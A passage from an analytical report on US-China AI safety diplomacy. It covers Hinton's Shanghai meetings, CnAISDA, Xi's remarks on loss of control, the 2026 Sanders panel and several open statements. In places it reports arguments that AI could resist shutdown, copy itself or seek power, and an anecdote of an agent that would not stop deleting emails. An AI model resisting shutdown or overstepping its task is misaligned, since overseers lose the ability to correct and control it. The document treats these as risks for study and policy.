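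Concordia AI had not heard Zheng speak publicly about such risks before, and thought the speech notable because he had briefed the Politburo in April. He may have told the Politburo the same thing then. Or he may have felt free to say it in July because the Politburo had by then published its own warning, or he may have changed his mind over the summer.

### Whom Hinton met in Shanghai

Hinton went to China in July 2025 for the Shanghai round of IDAIS and the World AI Conference. It was apparently his first trip there, which suggests that he took part in the 2024 Beijing dialogue remotely, if at all.

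On 24 July Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Yao also attended, as did Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. The meeting is much better evidence of access than IDAIS's reports of unnamed senior officials, because it has a known date, a photograph of Chen with Hinton, and an official account. That account, the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), mentions Hinton's Turing Award and Nobel Prize in Physics.

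It is less clear that Hinton's prizes got him the meeting with Chen. The city presented Chen's guests as experts attending the conference, and Schmidt and Mundie were at the same meeting without having won a major science prize. Chen had also been president of Tsinghua from 2012 to 2015, when Yao was already running an institute there. Yao might have helped Hinton as much as T. D. Lee helped Wolfgang Panofsky in 1988, but no published account identifies who arranged the meeting.

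During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. According to the official summary, Hinton told him that AI posed several safety risks and had to remain under human control, and that the subject was promising for international cooperation. In the city's English account of the meeting with Chen, Hinton and the other guests mostly praise Shanghai's progress and hope for more exchanges. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control in private, since he spoke about it constantly in public, but neither summary specifies the risks they discussed.

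In his public speech, Hinton compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who must either train it not to attack or get rid of it. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* quotes him as adding that getting rid of AI is not an option. *Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he then asked for an international coalition on AI safety. National safety institutes would study how to make a highly intelligent system want to be good. Hinton argued that this differs from making it intelligent, so countries could share the methods without giving away their most capable models.

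No such coalition followed. China did found an international organisation, but Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the opening of the same conference, so the government must have planned it before Hinton spoke. The World AI Cooperation Organization launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. It mainly provides training and technical help to developing countries.

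According to DIGITIMES, Hinton later told the Financial Times that many Chinese officials understood AI's existential risks better than their Western counterparts, and mentioned his discussions in Shanghai. He is a good judge of whether someone has understood the technical argument, but the officials he met had chosen to receive him and had good reason to show interest.

Dong, of Tsinghua, was less encouraged. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong describes scientists and policymakers from many countries nodding gravely at Hinton's speech, and considers the apparent consensus misleading. Hinton had by then given much the same speech for two years. Officials may nod along to a famous speaker and then carry on as before.

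### How senior scholars built CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a more lasting result of Chinese experts' contacts with foreigners. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2023 some of them signed international statements, and China attended the British summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes there, and the Chinese group then wanted a counterpart.

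The idea of a national AI safety institute came up in public at a Beijing conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists responded warmly to a remark by the American-based physicist Max Tegmark. In July the party's Central Committee included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals for the next five years. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become the institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent it, but months passed without an official announcement.

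In February 2025 the experts presented CnAISDA alongside the AI summit in Paris. Because it is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry, the government did not have to choose one over the others. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the launch with Xue's institute at Tsinghua, where CnAISDA has its address and telephone number.

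The new body's best-known scholars are Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. The scientists supplied much of its credibility, but its most visible advocate was Fu Ying, a former diplomat who was not listed on its website. She explained its purpose to foreign governments. She introduced it in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper, where she also disagreed with Bengio about the dangers of publishing powerful models openly.

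A document from the launch called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. IDAIS had asked for red lines in Beijing and warning thresholds in Venice, and Yao, Xue and Fu had been involved in both groups. This is probably the clearest sign that ideas from IDAIS reached an organisation close to the Chinese state, though the same people may have been repeating themselves. The document does not set rules that companies must obey.

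In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff or budget of its own and, unlike the British institute, did not test models. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while the scholars behind it were genuinely worried.

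That July it organised the World AI Conference's first main session on safety, where Hinton, Yao and Bengio spoke. Huo Fupeng, an official at a centre under China's main economic planning agency, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government", the first time an official had confirmed this in public. At the same session, an expanded group of 22 companies endorsed a revised set of voluntary safety commitments. The revision mentioned risks in "frontier fields" without defining them.

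### Did the scientists change Xi's mind?

Xi opened the World AI Conference himself on 17 July 2026. In his speech, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Yao and his colleagues had for years wanted a Chinese leader to say something like this.

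Whether they had anything to do with it depends partly on who spoke first. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) sets out the official statements from 2024 onwards, and the rest of the sequence comes from the Carnegie researchers, MIRI, Concordia AI and Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

| Date | Who | What they said |
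|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue | AI must always be under human control |
| July 2023 | China's ambassador to the UN | AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" |
| October 2023 | Yao and the other IDAIS signatories | Uncontrolled development poses unacceptable risks |
| September 2024 | Safety framework, under the internet regulator's guidance | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
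| April 2025 | Politburo, after Zheng's lecture | AI brings unprecedented risks and needs monitoring, warning and emergency systems |
| July 2025 | Zheng | AI in charge of its own training might exceed human control |
| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | AI's intelligence might leap suddenly, and developers should prevent loss of control |
| July 2026 | Xi | Governments should forestall loss of control |
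| By October 2026 | New safety framework | AI may show a self-accelerating trend |

On one reading, the experts gradually persuaded the leadership. Xi's phrase about human control is almost identical to the one Xue's committee used five years earlier. His list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response matches the summary of the session at which Zheng lectured. The safety framework also looks like experts' work. The Carnegie Endowment describes its second version as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, and China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained that version on the regulator's website. Singer and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that the scholars around CnAISDA were influencing the leaders' thinking.

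The other reading is that the leaders had already made the subject safe to discuss. The ambassador compared AI to a runaway horse three months before IDAIS existed, and Zheng gave his warning after the Politburo had published one. A state that chooses its lecturers, appoints its university presidents and backs the experts' association is likely to hear from people who know roughly what it will accept. Western observers faced a similar problem with the Soviet academicians at Pugwash.

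Xi may also have meant something different by "control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out that Chinese policymakers use the word for political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She believes this was Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI, although he had applied the idea to future technologies in general in January. She still isn't convinced that he is worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

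Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas Chinese leaders used to mention it briefly near the end of a speech. In her explanation, the dangers of Chinese models seemed remote while the models were far behind, but now that they are close to the best American ones, Beijing has more reason to take an interest and to look responsible abroad. This gives persuasion by scientists little role. Lu leaves open whether the new emphasis on safety is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects it to lead mainly to more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers may publish.

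Visitors to the 2026 conference disagreed just as much. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that people close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information. He doubts that proposals about AI escaping control will get far with them. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and thought the meaning of *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, was starting to change. He quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". The two may have talked to different people, since Graylin relied on contacts near the regulators and Triolo paid more attention to the safety institutes.

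The two readings can be combined. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who traces the ideas in Chinese AI rules to their sources, said on a Center for Humane Technology podcast that senior leaders are the "ultimate backstop". They can stop an idea they dislike, but they have no opinion on most details, so scholars and companies supply those details. His example is the term "deep synthesis". The technology company Tencent promoted it because "deepfakes" sounded bad, and it ended up in the title of a regulation.

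Loss of control probably followed a similar pattern, in which scholars such as Xue and Yao provided words and arguments that the leaders took up once Chinese models became powerful enough for the subject to matter. If so, the scientists influenced how the leadership described the danger more than whether it cared. The evidence for Yao's influence is weaker than for Xue's, whose committee at least used a phrase that matches the leadership's.

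Better evidence could still change this picture, and the most useful would be Zheng's lecture and any instructions he received. He would deserve much of the credit for what the Politburo said next if party officials had asked for a talk about industry and he added a warning about AI that improves itself, but not if the instructions already mentioned loss of control.

Sheehan's method would also work better on an unusual proposal, such as the Venice demand for proof of safety before release, than on a common phrase like "under human control", which two people could easily come up with independently.

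Another test comes when the scientists disagree with the official line. In September 2026 Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's call to slow down AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Five months earlier Yao had signed the London statement, which called for delaying some releases until the models were safe enough. If he repeats that request in Beijing and the government later adopts it, the case that scientists can influence the leadership will be much stronger. If he drops the subject, he is more likely speaking within limits the leadership has set.

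The rules should show what officials mean by safety, even if they don't show who persuaded whom. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should detect and block improper behaviour and leave final decisions to users, which would fit a concern with either alignment or control of information. Future tests may reveal more, because a regulator worried about alignment would check whether a model deceives its developers or tries to copy itself, while one worried mainly about information would check what the model says about Taiwan.

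## The April 2026 Capitol Hill panel with Chinese scholars

Xue Lan chairs a government expert committee, which helps him get ideas into Chinese policy. In Washington in the spring of 2026, critics treated that position as a reason an American senator should not have invited him to speak.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, chaired a public discussion at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April about the danger of losing control of AI. His guests included Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online from China.

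Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the discussion lasted about 75 minutes and that viewers could follow it live. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* describes the audience in the room as largely congressional staff and progressive activists.

### What the speakers argued

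None of the four had won the Turing Award, but Sanders quoted three winners in his opening remarks: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He then asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, or whether Yao was when he spoke of "existential risks".

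Tegmark thought they were "sugarcoating it". Krueger put the risk above 50 per cent if nobody acts, and said Hinton's estimate was about 50 per cent before he adjusted it for the views of other experts. Zeng agreed that the danger was real, but also worried about people misunderstanding the systems they already had. Sanders asked Xue about diplomacy instead.

Krueger said people could lose control of AI because companies want to build systems that work for long periods without supervision, but researchers cannot reliably give such systems the goals they intend, or detect when they have failed to do so. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. He gave the example of a researcher at Meta who asked an AI system to tidy an inbox and could not get it to stop deleting emails.

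Zeng's institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human behaviour, which AI systems learn from human data. He also suggested that perfectly safe AI might be mathematically impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. That argument was loose, because their results rule out a general method that settles every case but leave open whether someone could prove a particular system safe. Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger about the long run, and thought a superintelligent system might learn altruism if people treated weaker species better.

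Tegmark made the main argument for working with China. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew the other did not want a nuclear war. Similarly, neither the US nor the Chinese government wants an AI system to overthrow it, so each could believe the other has a selfish reason for restraint. This reasoning works only if both governments think the danger is real. Tegmark expected the incentives to align once national security officials understood the danger better, which implies that many did not yet understand it well.

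The speakers' proposals were fairly modest:

- Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as drug and car makers do.
- Krueger wanted development to slow down, and complained that the United States had never seriously asked China to join in.
- Xue proposed "safe zones" where scientists from both countries could develop safety standards, technology and protocols despite the wider rivalry. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI.
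- Zeng opposed giving AI any decision over nuclear weapons, and asked for measures that governments could actually carry out.

When Sanders asked about China's rules, Xue described them and admitted they had weaknesses. Neither he nor Zeng told Congress what to put into American law.

### The case against the panel

Much of the criticism came before the panel began. In a post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would soon negotiate with China about AI himself, accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He also compared the invitation to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, for economic advice, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. He thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

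Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, went further that morning, calling Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security". The remarks quoted in Crooks and Liars' *House Intelligence Chair Calls Bernie Sanders A 'Threat To National Security'* (2026) were about Sanders's politics and his Cold War visit to the Soviet Union, and did not mention the two scholars or their work.

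Investors in AI also objected. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the Chinese involvement "concerning". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence technology company Palantir, said China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back.

Fox News (2026) focused on the guests' positions. It reported that Xue taught at a university funded by the Communist Party and chaired a committee backed by the science ministry, and that Zeng was connected with the same committee. It also quoted one of them telling *TIME* that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". (The article calls him "Li", but presumably means Zeng.) A convenor who had read the track II handbooks would have seen that involvement as a reason to invite him.

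Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute think tank, made the most measured objection in the Fox report. He respected some of Sanders's worries about AI but did not think Americans should discuss them in partnership with a foreign adversary.

After the event, the Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. It said that Zeng and Xue had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails, which overstated their remarks. In the transcript, neither proposes a larger role for the UN. Xue mentions UN bodies among several international efforts that he considers fragmented, and Zeng recalls briefing the Security Council.

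Jack Butler made a better argument in his column for a Wall Street Journal newsletter, which Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reprints at length. In response to the Cold War analogy, he wrote that the Soviet Union often broke its agreements and that only American strength made it comply. He also pointed out, as nobody on the panel had, that the Chinese government uses advanced technology to repress minorities and monitor everyone else. Sanders asked Xue how China regulates AI and protects children online, but not how the state uses AI against its critics, so Xue could present the system as a sensible balance between innovation and safety without having to defend its worst features.

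### The replies

Before the panel began, Sanders answered Bessent and Andreessen by telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down together too. He accepted that the two countries were competing but did not think this ruled out cooperation on safety (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

The comparison is a good answer to the charge that talking to Chinese people is disloyal in itself, but a weaker one to Bessent, who had complained about foreigners advising on American rules. A president goes to a summit to bargain for his own country, while Sanders had invited guests to help explain a problem to an American audience. The guests' remarks would have been a stronger defence, but they had not yet spoken when Sanders made the comparison.

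The day after the panel, Sanders again invoked the authority of scientists. In a post quoted in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), he wrote that he could not understand how anyone could ignore warnings from the world's leading AI scientists. Critics had asked why Chinese scholars should be the ones to deliver those warnings in the Capitol, but had mostly not disputed the warnings themselves.

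Other defenders looked at who was behind the attacks. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* singles out Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. The group gets its money from a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm, Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million. People with large investments in AI have an obvious reason to dislike a senator who wants to slow it down. That matters when judging Andreessen and Lonsdale, but it doesn't answer Butler's point about Soviet compliance, and there is no sign that money explains Crawford's hostility.

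Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue is dean, gave Chinese readers a much calmer account. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) described a "joint warning" and a "rare alignment" between the two countries' scholars, without mentioning the controversy. But the speakers had issued no joint text, and Zeng had openly disagreed with Krueger.

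According to the institute's account, Xue also proposed mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risks. These proposals are more specific than anything he says in Pekingnology's transcript. A week later, the institute published his answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). This version includes a question about geopolitical rivalry that Sanders does not ask in the transcript, so the published text may come partly from a prepared script.

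American witnesses in Congress also routinely prepare their answers. But the publicity gives some support to a complaint by Joe Grogan, who advised Trump on domestic policy in 2019 and 2020. In Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), Grogan wrote that many people thought the scholars' presence had helped legitimise China's approach to AI. An appearance at the Capitol was certainly useful to Tsinghua, but Grogan does not identify any harm to the United States.

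### Why standing gave so little cover

Sanders introduced Xue as the chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and Zeng as one of its members, to show that they were worth hearing. Fox News cited the same committee as evidence that they were too close to the Chinese state. Grogan overstated their positions by calling them "top Chinese AI officials".

A state-backed post can protect its holder in Beijing because it shows the leadership's trust, but hostile politicians in Washington took that trust to mean that the holder spoke for the leadership. Academicians would probably face this problem too. Yao might have fared even worse than Xue, because Sanders's critics could have quoted the letter Xi wrote to Yao.

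The critics exaggerated when they called the scholars officials or czars, since the committee only advises a ministry, but they had some reason to care about its membership. Zeng told the panel that scientists must keep "a very independent role", and an American listener could reasonably wonder how independent members of a government committee are. Inviting Chinese scholars without such ties would address that doubt but raise the autonomy dilemma, because officials in Beijing could ignore them.

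Sanders also mentioned that Xue was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, but this American credential made no visible difference either.

Sanders, the most prominent person on the stage, attracted much of the hostility. He was a democratic socialist whom many of the critics had opposed for years, so he could do little to protect the others from political attacks. Crawford talked about the Soviet Union, Bessent about Venezuela, and Butler about Henry Wallace, the former vice-president whose 1948 presidential campaign had communist support. American participants in Pugwash had faced similar accusations in the early 1960s. Tegmark and Krueger attracted little personal criticism, perhaps because the critics had more to gain from attacking Sanders.

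Sanders was also sponsoring a bill that made the panel easier to attack. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed an immediate federal ban on building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed wider regulation. Even Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the ban "idiocy" and warned that it would help China. Critics could present the Chinese guests as allies in a plan to slow American companies, although neither guest mentioned data centres.

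The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* soon took the accusation further, suggesting that Beijing was orchestrating a campaign against data centres through Sanders. In July, *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) brought up the panel again after OpenAI reported that covert operations from China had used its models to produce posts criticising data centres. Rosen gives no evidence that Xue or Zeng were involved in those operations, and acknowledges OpenAI's finding that the operations had little effect. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, told Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, that Chinese state media usually exploit arguments Americans are already having.

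Sanders announced the guests in advance, which gave all these critics time to organise. Representative Pat Harrigan was attacking the invitation two days before the event. A private meeting would have avoided most of this, but Sanders wanted the public to hear the warning.

Xue's earlier work with Americans suggests that the setting mattered a good deal. He had signed IDAIS statements alongside American scientists in Beijing and Venice in 2024, apparently without a comparable reaction. Those meetings took place abroad, no American politician hosted them, and they had no connection with a bill in Congress. But they also included Turing laureates, and there was less argument in Washington about data centres at the time. One episode is not enough to tell which of these differences explains the reaction.

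The episode also doesn't show that a laureate in the room would have changed the reaction. Sanders had appeared with Hinton at Georgetown University in November 2025. In September 2026 he arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). None of the announced speakers was from China. If that briefing caused less trouble, its privacy and the absence of Chinese guests would explain this at least as well as Hinton's prizes. A public event with both Hinton and Xue, preferably with a Republican host, would be a better test.

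### The panel and the official talks

Two weeks after the panel, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI. The panel probably had nothing to do with the agreement, because the two governments had evidently taken up the subject before the scholars spoke. Sanders told the audience he had read the previous week that AI safety would be on the summit's agenda. That may not have been settled, since the Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the governments were still considering it.

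In the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* of 11 May, Sanders recalled the scientists' warning and welcomed the plan to discuss AI. He wanted the leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop red lines, to make sure models were safe, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. The governments' announced agenda was much narrower and dealt mainly with keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

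The attacks did not stop the talks either. Bessent, who had objected to hearing from Chinese scholars, soon explained why the administration was discussing guardrails with the Chinese government. He told CNBC that Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The two positions are more consistent than they look, since he had wanted the United States to set the standard all along.

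Supporters of the talks also made arguments that suited Washington better than Sanders's appeal to common humanity. In July, former officials said in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the meetings could give the United States valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Later, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on testing and using advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. By then, senators who wanted cooperation with China could present it as finishing what the president had begun.

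## Open statements with famous signatories, and experiments on what a famous name does

Bernie Sanders quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao to give the Capitol panel scientific authority, though none of them was there. Organisers of open statements borrow authority in much the same way, by writing a short text, asking well-known people to sign it, and publishing the names. Signatories don't have to travel or meet anyone from a rival country, so an organiser can collect hundreds of signatures in the time it takes to arrange one dialogue.

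### Testimony or endorsement

If forty seismologists sign a letter warning that a dam stands on an active fault, a minister who knows no geology has good reason to worry. If forty footballers sign the same letter, the minister learns only that somebody ran a good campaign. Most statements on AI have both sorts of signatory, so it helps to ask three questions:

- Do the signatories know about the matter on which they are speaking?
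- Did they write the text?
- Would it persuade someone who could not see the names?

The signatories' expertise matters more when a statement gives no evidence. Readers can check evidence whoever signed the statement, but without it they have only the signatories' knowledge to rely on. That can be enough if the signatories are experts in the subject, just as patients often accept a surgeon's advice without seeing the scan.

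Authorship matters because people who write a text together have to agree on each claim and can later explain what they meant, whereas signing takes a minute. Most open statements are weak on shared authorship, including the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Russell wrote and Einstein signed. IDAIS does better. Tsinghua IIIS reports that the scientists and governance experts in London drafted their statement during the three-day meeting.

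### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement calling for the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same sort of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named the Chinese signatories as Zeng Yi and two Tsinghua professors, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan.

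Most signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* knew the technology. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and standard textbook authors. It also names a third Turing laureate, Martin Hellman, who won for cryptography. The signatory list openly separates AI scientists from "other notable figures" and puts Hellman in the second group, with Bill Gates and the congressman Ted Lieu.

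Few of the signatories probably helped write the one-sentence statement, but it is so short that they could hardly have misunderstood it. It contains no evidence, so its weight depends on who signed it. The signatures are strong evidence only that many of the people building AI thought it might kill everyone. Some readers found the company heads especially credible because they were warning about their own products, while others suspected them of advertising how powerful those products were. The statement includes no specific actions for governments to take.

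The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said within days of the statement that his government was looking at the warning carefully, and about a week later he announced the summit held at Bletchley Park. But he had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement came out, so they may have persuaded him in person. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the 22-word sentence to the European Parliament that September.

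### The call for red lines

The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Two non-profits organised the call with Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The call's announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported that more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers.

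The Global Call for AI Red Lines website now reports more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The 15 seem to include two climate scientists who held posts at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize as an organisation.

Chinese support was much broader than in 2023. Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang all signed. Global Call for AI Red Lines also lists Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Liang Zheng, vice dean of Xue's institute at Tsinghua. The Beijing Academy and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed as organisations.

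Almost none of the signatories could vouch for everything in the text, but together their expertise covers most of it. Hinton, Bengio and Yao can judge whether AI might escape human control. Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty, probably knows more than any computer scientist about what happens to a ban after states sign it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, knows what one of the leading companies is building. It is less clear what expertise the actor Stephen Fry adds on these subjects.

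The call does worse on the other two questions. People sign by filling in a form, and the organisers warn that the explanations on their website may not reflect every signatory's views. A reader who could not see the names would learn that governments should prohibit something, but not what. The campaign gives examples, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, but it does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

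Two days after the launch, Bengio mentioned the call in a briefing to the UN Security Council. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he gave it one sentence and described the signatories as "200 experts", a description that does not fit Fry. The president of South Korea, Lee Jae-myung, who was chairing the meeting, then recalled Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub. He added that the cub might grow up to be a beloved companion, like the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*.

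China and the United States, the governments that mattered most, kept to their existing positions. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, told the Council that AI must remain under human control and that the UN should play the central role in governing it. He didn't mention the call. Michael Kratsios, the American delegate and director of the White House science office, listed "so-called existential risk" among what he called ideological fixations that hold back progress. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

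The organisers had suggested that states endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios led the American delegation there and repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The campaign reports more success with other countries. It says it has engaged diplomats from more than twenty of them and held six workshops in six months, where the same six areas of risk kept coming up. The famous names may have helped to attract participants to this diplomatic work. The campaign is less careful about leaders in its account of progress since the launch. It lists Pope Francis among those who have backed binding international guardrails, but he died five months before the launch. It also lists the American vice president, JD Vance, even though his administration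 sent Kratsios to New Delhi.

### Scientists, royalty and Steve Bannon

On 22 October 2025 Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely.

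The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had more than 700 signatories at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The statement has since reached 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from another group's petition. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as Chinese signatories.

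Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed alongside Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, evangelical leaders and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* reports that the organisers included Bannon and Beck to appeal to Donald Trump's movement. Tegmark told CBS that the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism had now gone mainstream.

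A few of the non-scientists did bring relevant knowledge. Mike Mullen had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Susan Rice had been national security adviser, so both could judge whether a race to build such systems would make the United States safer. The entertainers could not judge that, or the science. One might defend them as evidence of public buy-in, but a poll is better evidence, and the institute had one. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would wait until someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

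Tegmark overstated the poll's findings. In Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's announcement, he says that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who favoured unregulated development.

The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said in the same announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the text calls for a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a moratorium. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares, another prominent advocate of AI safety, would have written a different text but signed to avoid quarrelling over small differences. Mowshowitz signed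 for the same reason.

The celebrity signatories drew coverage away from the scientists. In September, AFP's headline on the red lines call was *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). A month later, its headline on the superintelligence petition put "Celebrities" first, and its opening sentence named Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Bannon. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) led with Harry, will.i.am and Bannon. Harry's signature may have brought the story more readers, but the coverage focused on him, and a casual reader could easily have missed that two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award had signed.

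The White House was unimpressed, and Sriram Krishnan called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Kratsios had already dismissed existential risk, and a week earlier David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Sacks and Krishnan as key architects of the administration's AI policy, so Krishnan's comment was about as close to an official answer as the signatories could expect. In Congress, Democratic Representative Don Beyer urged developers and policymakers to consider the danger.

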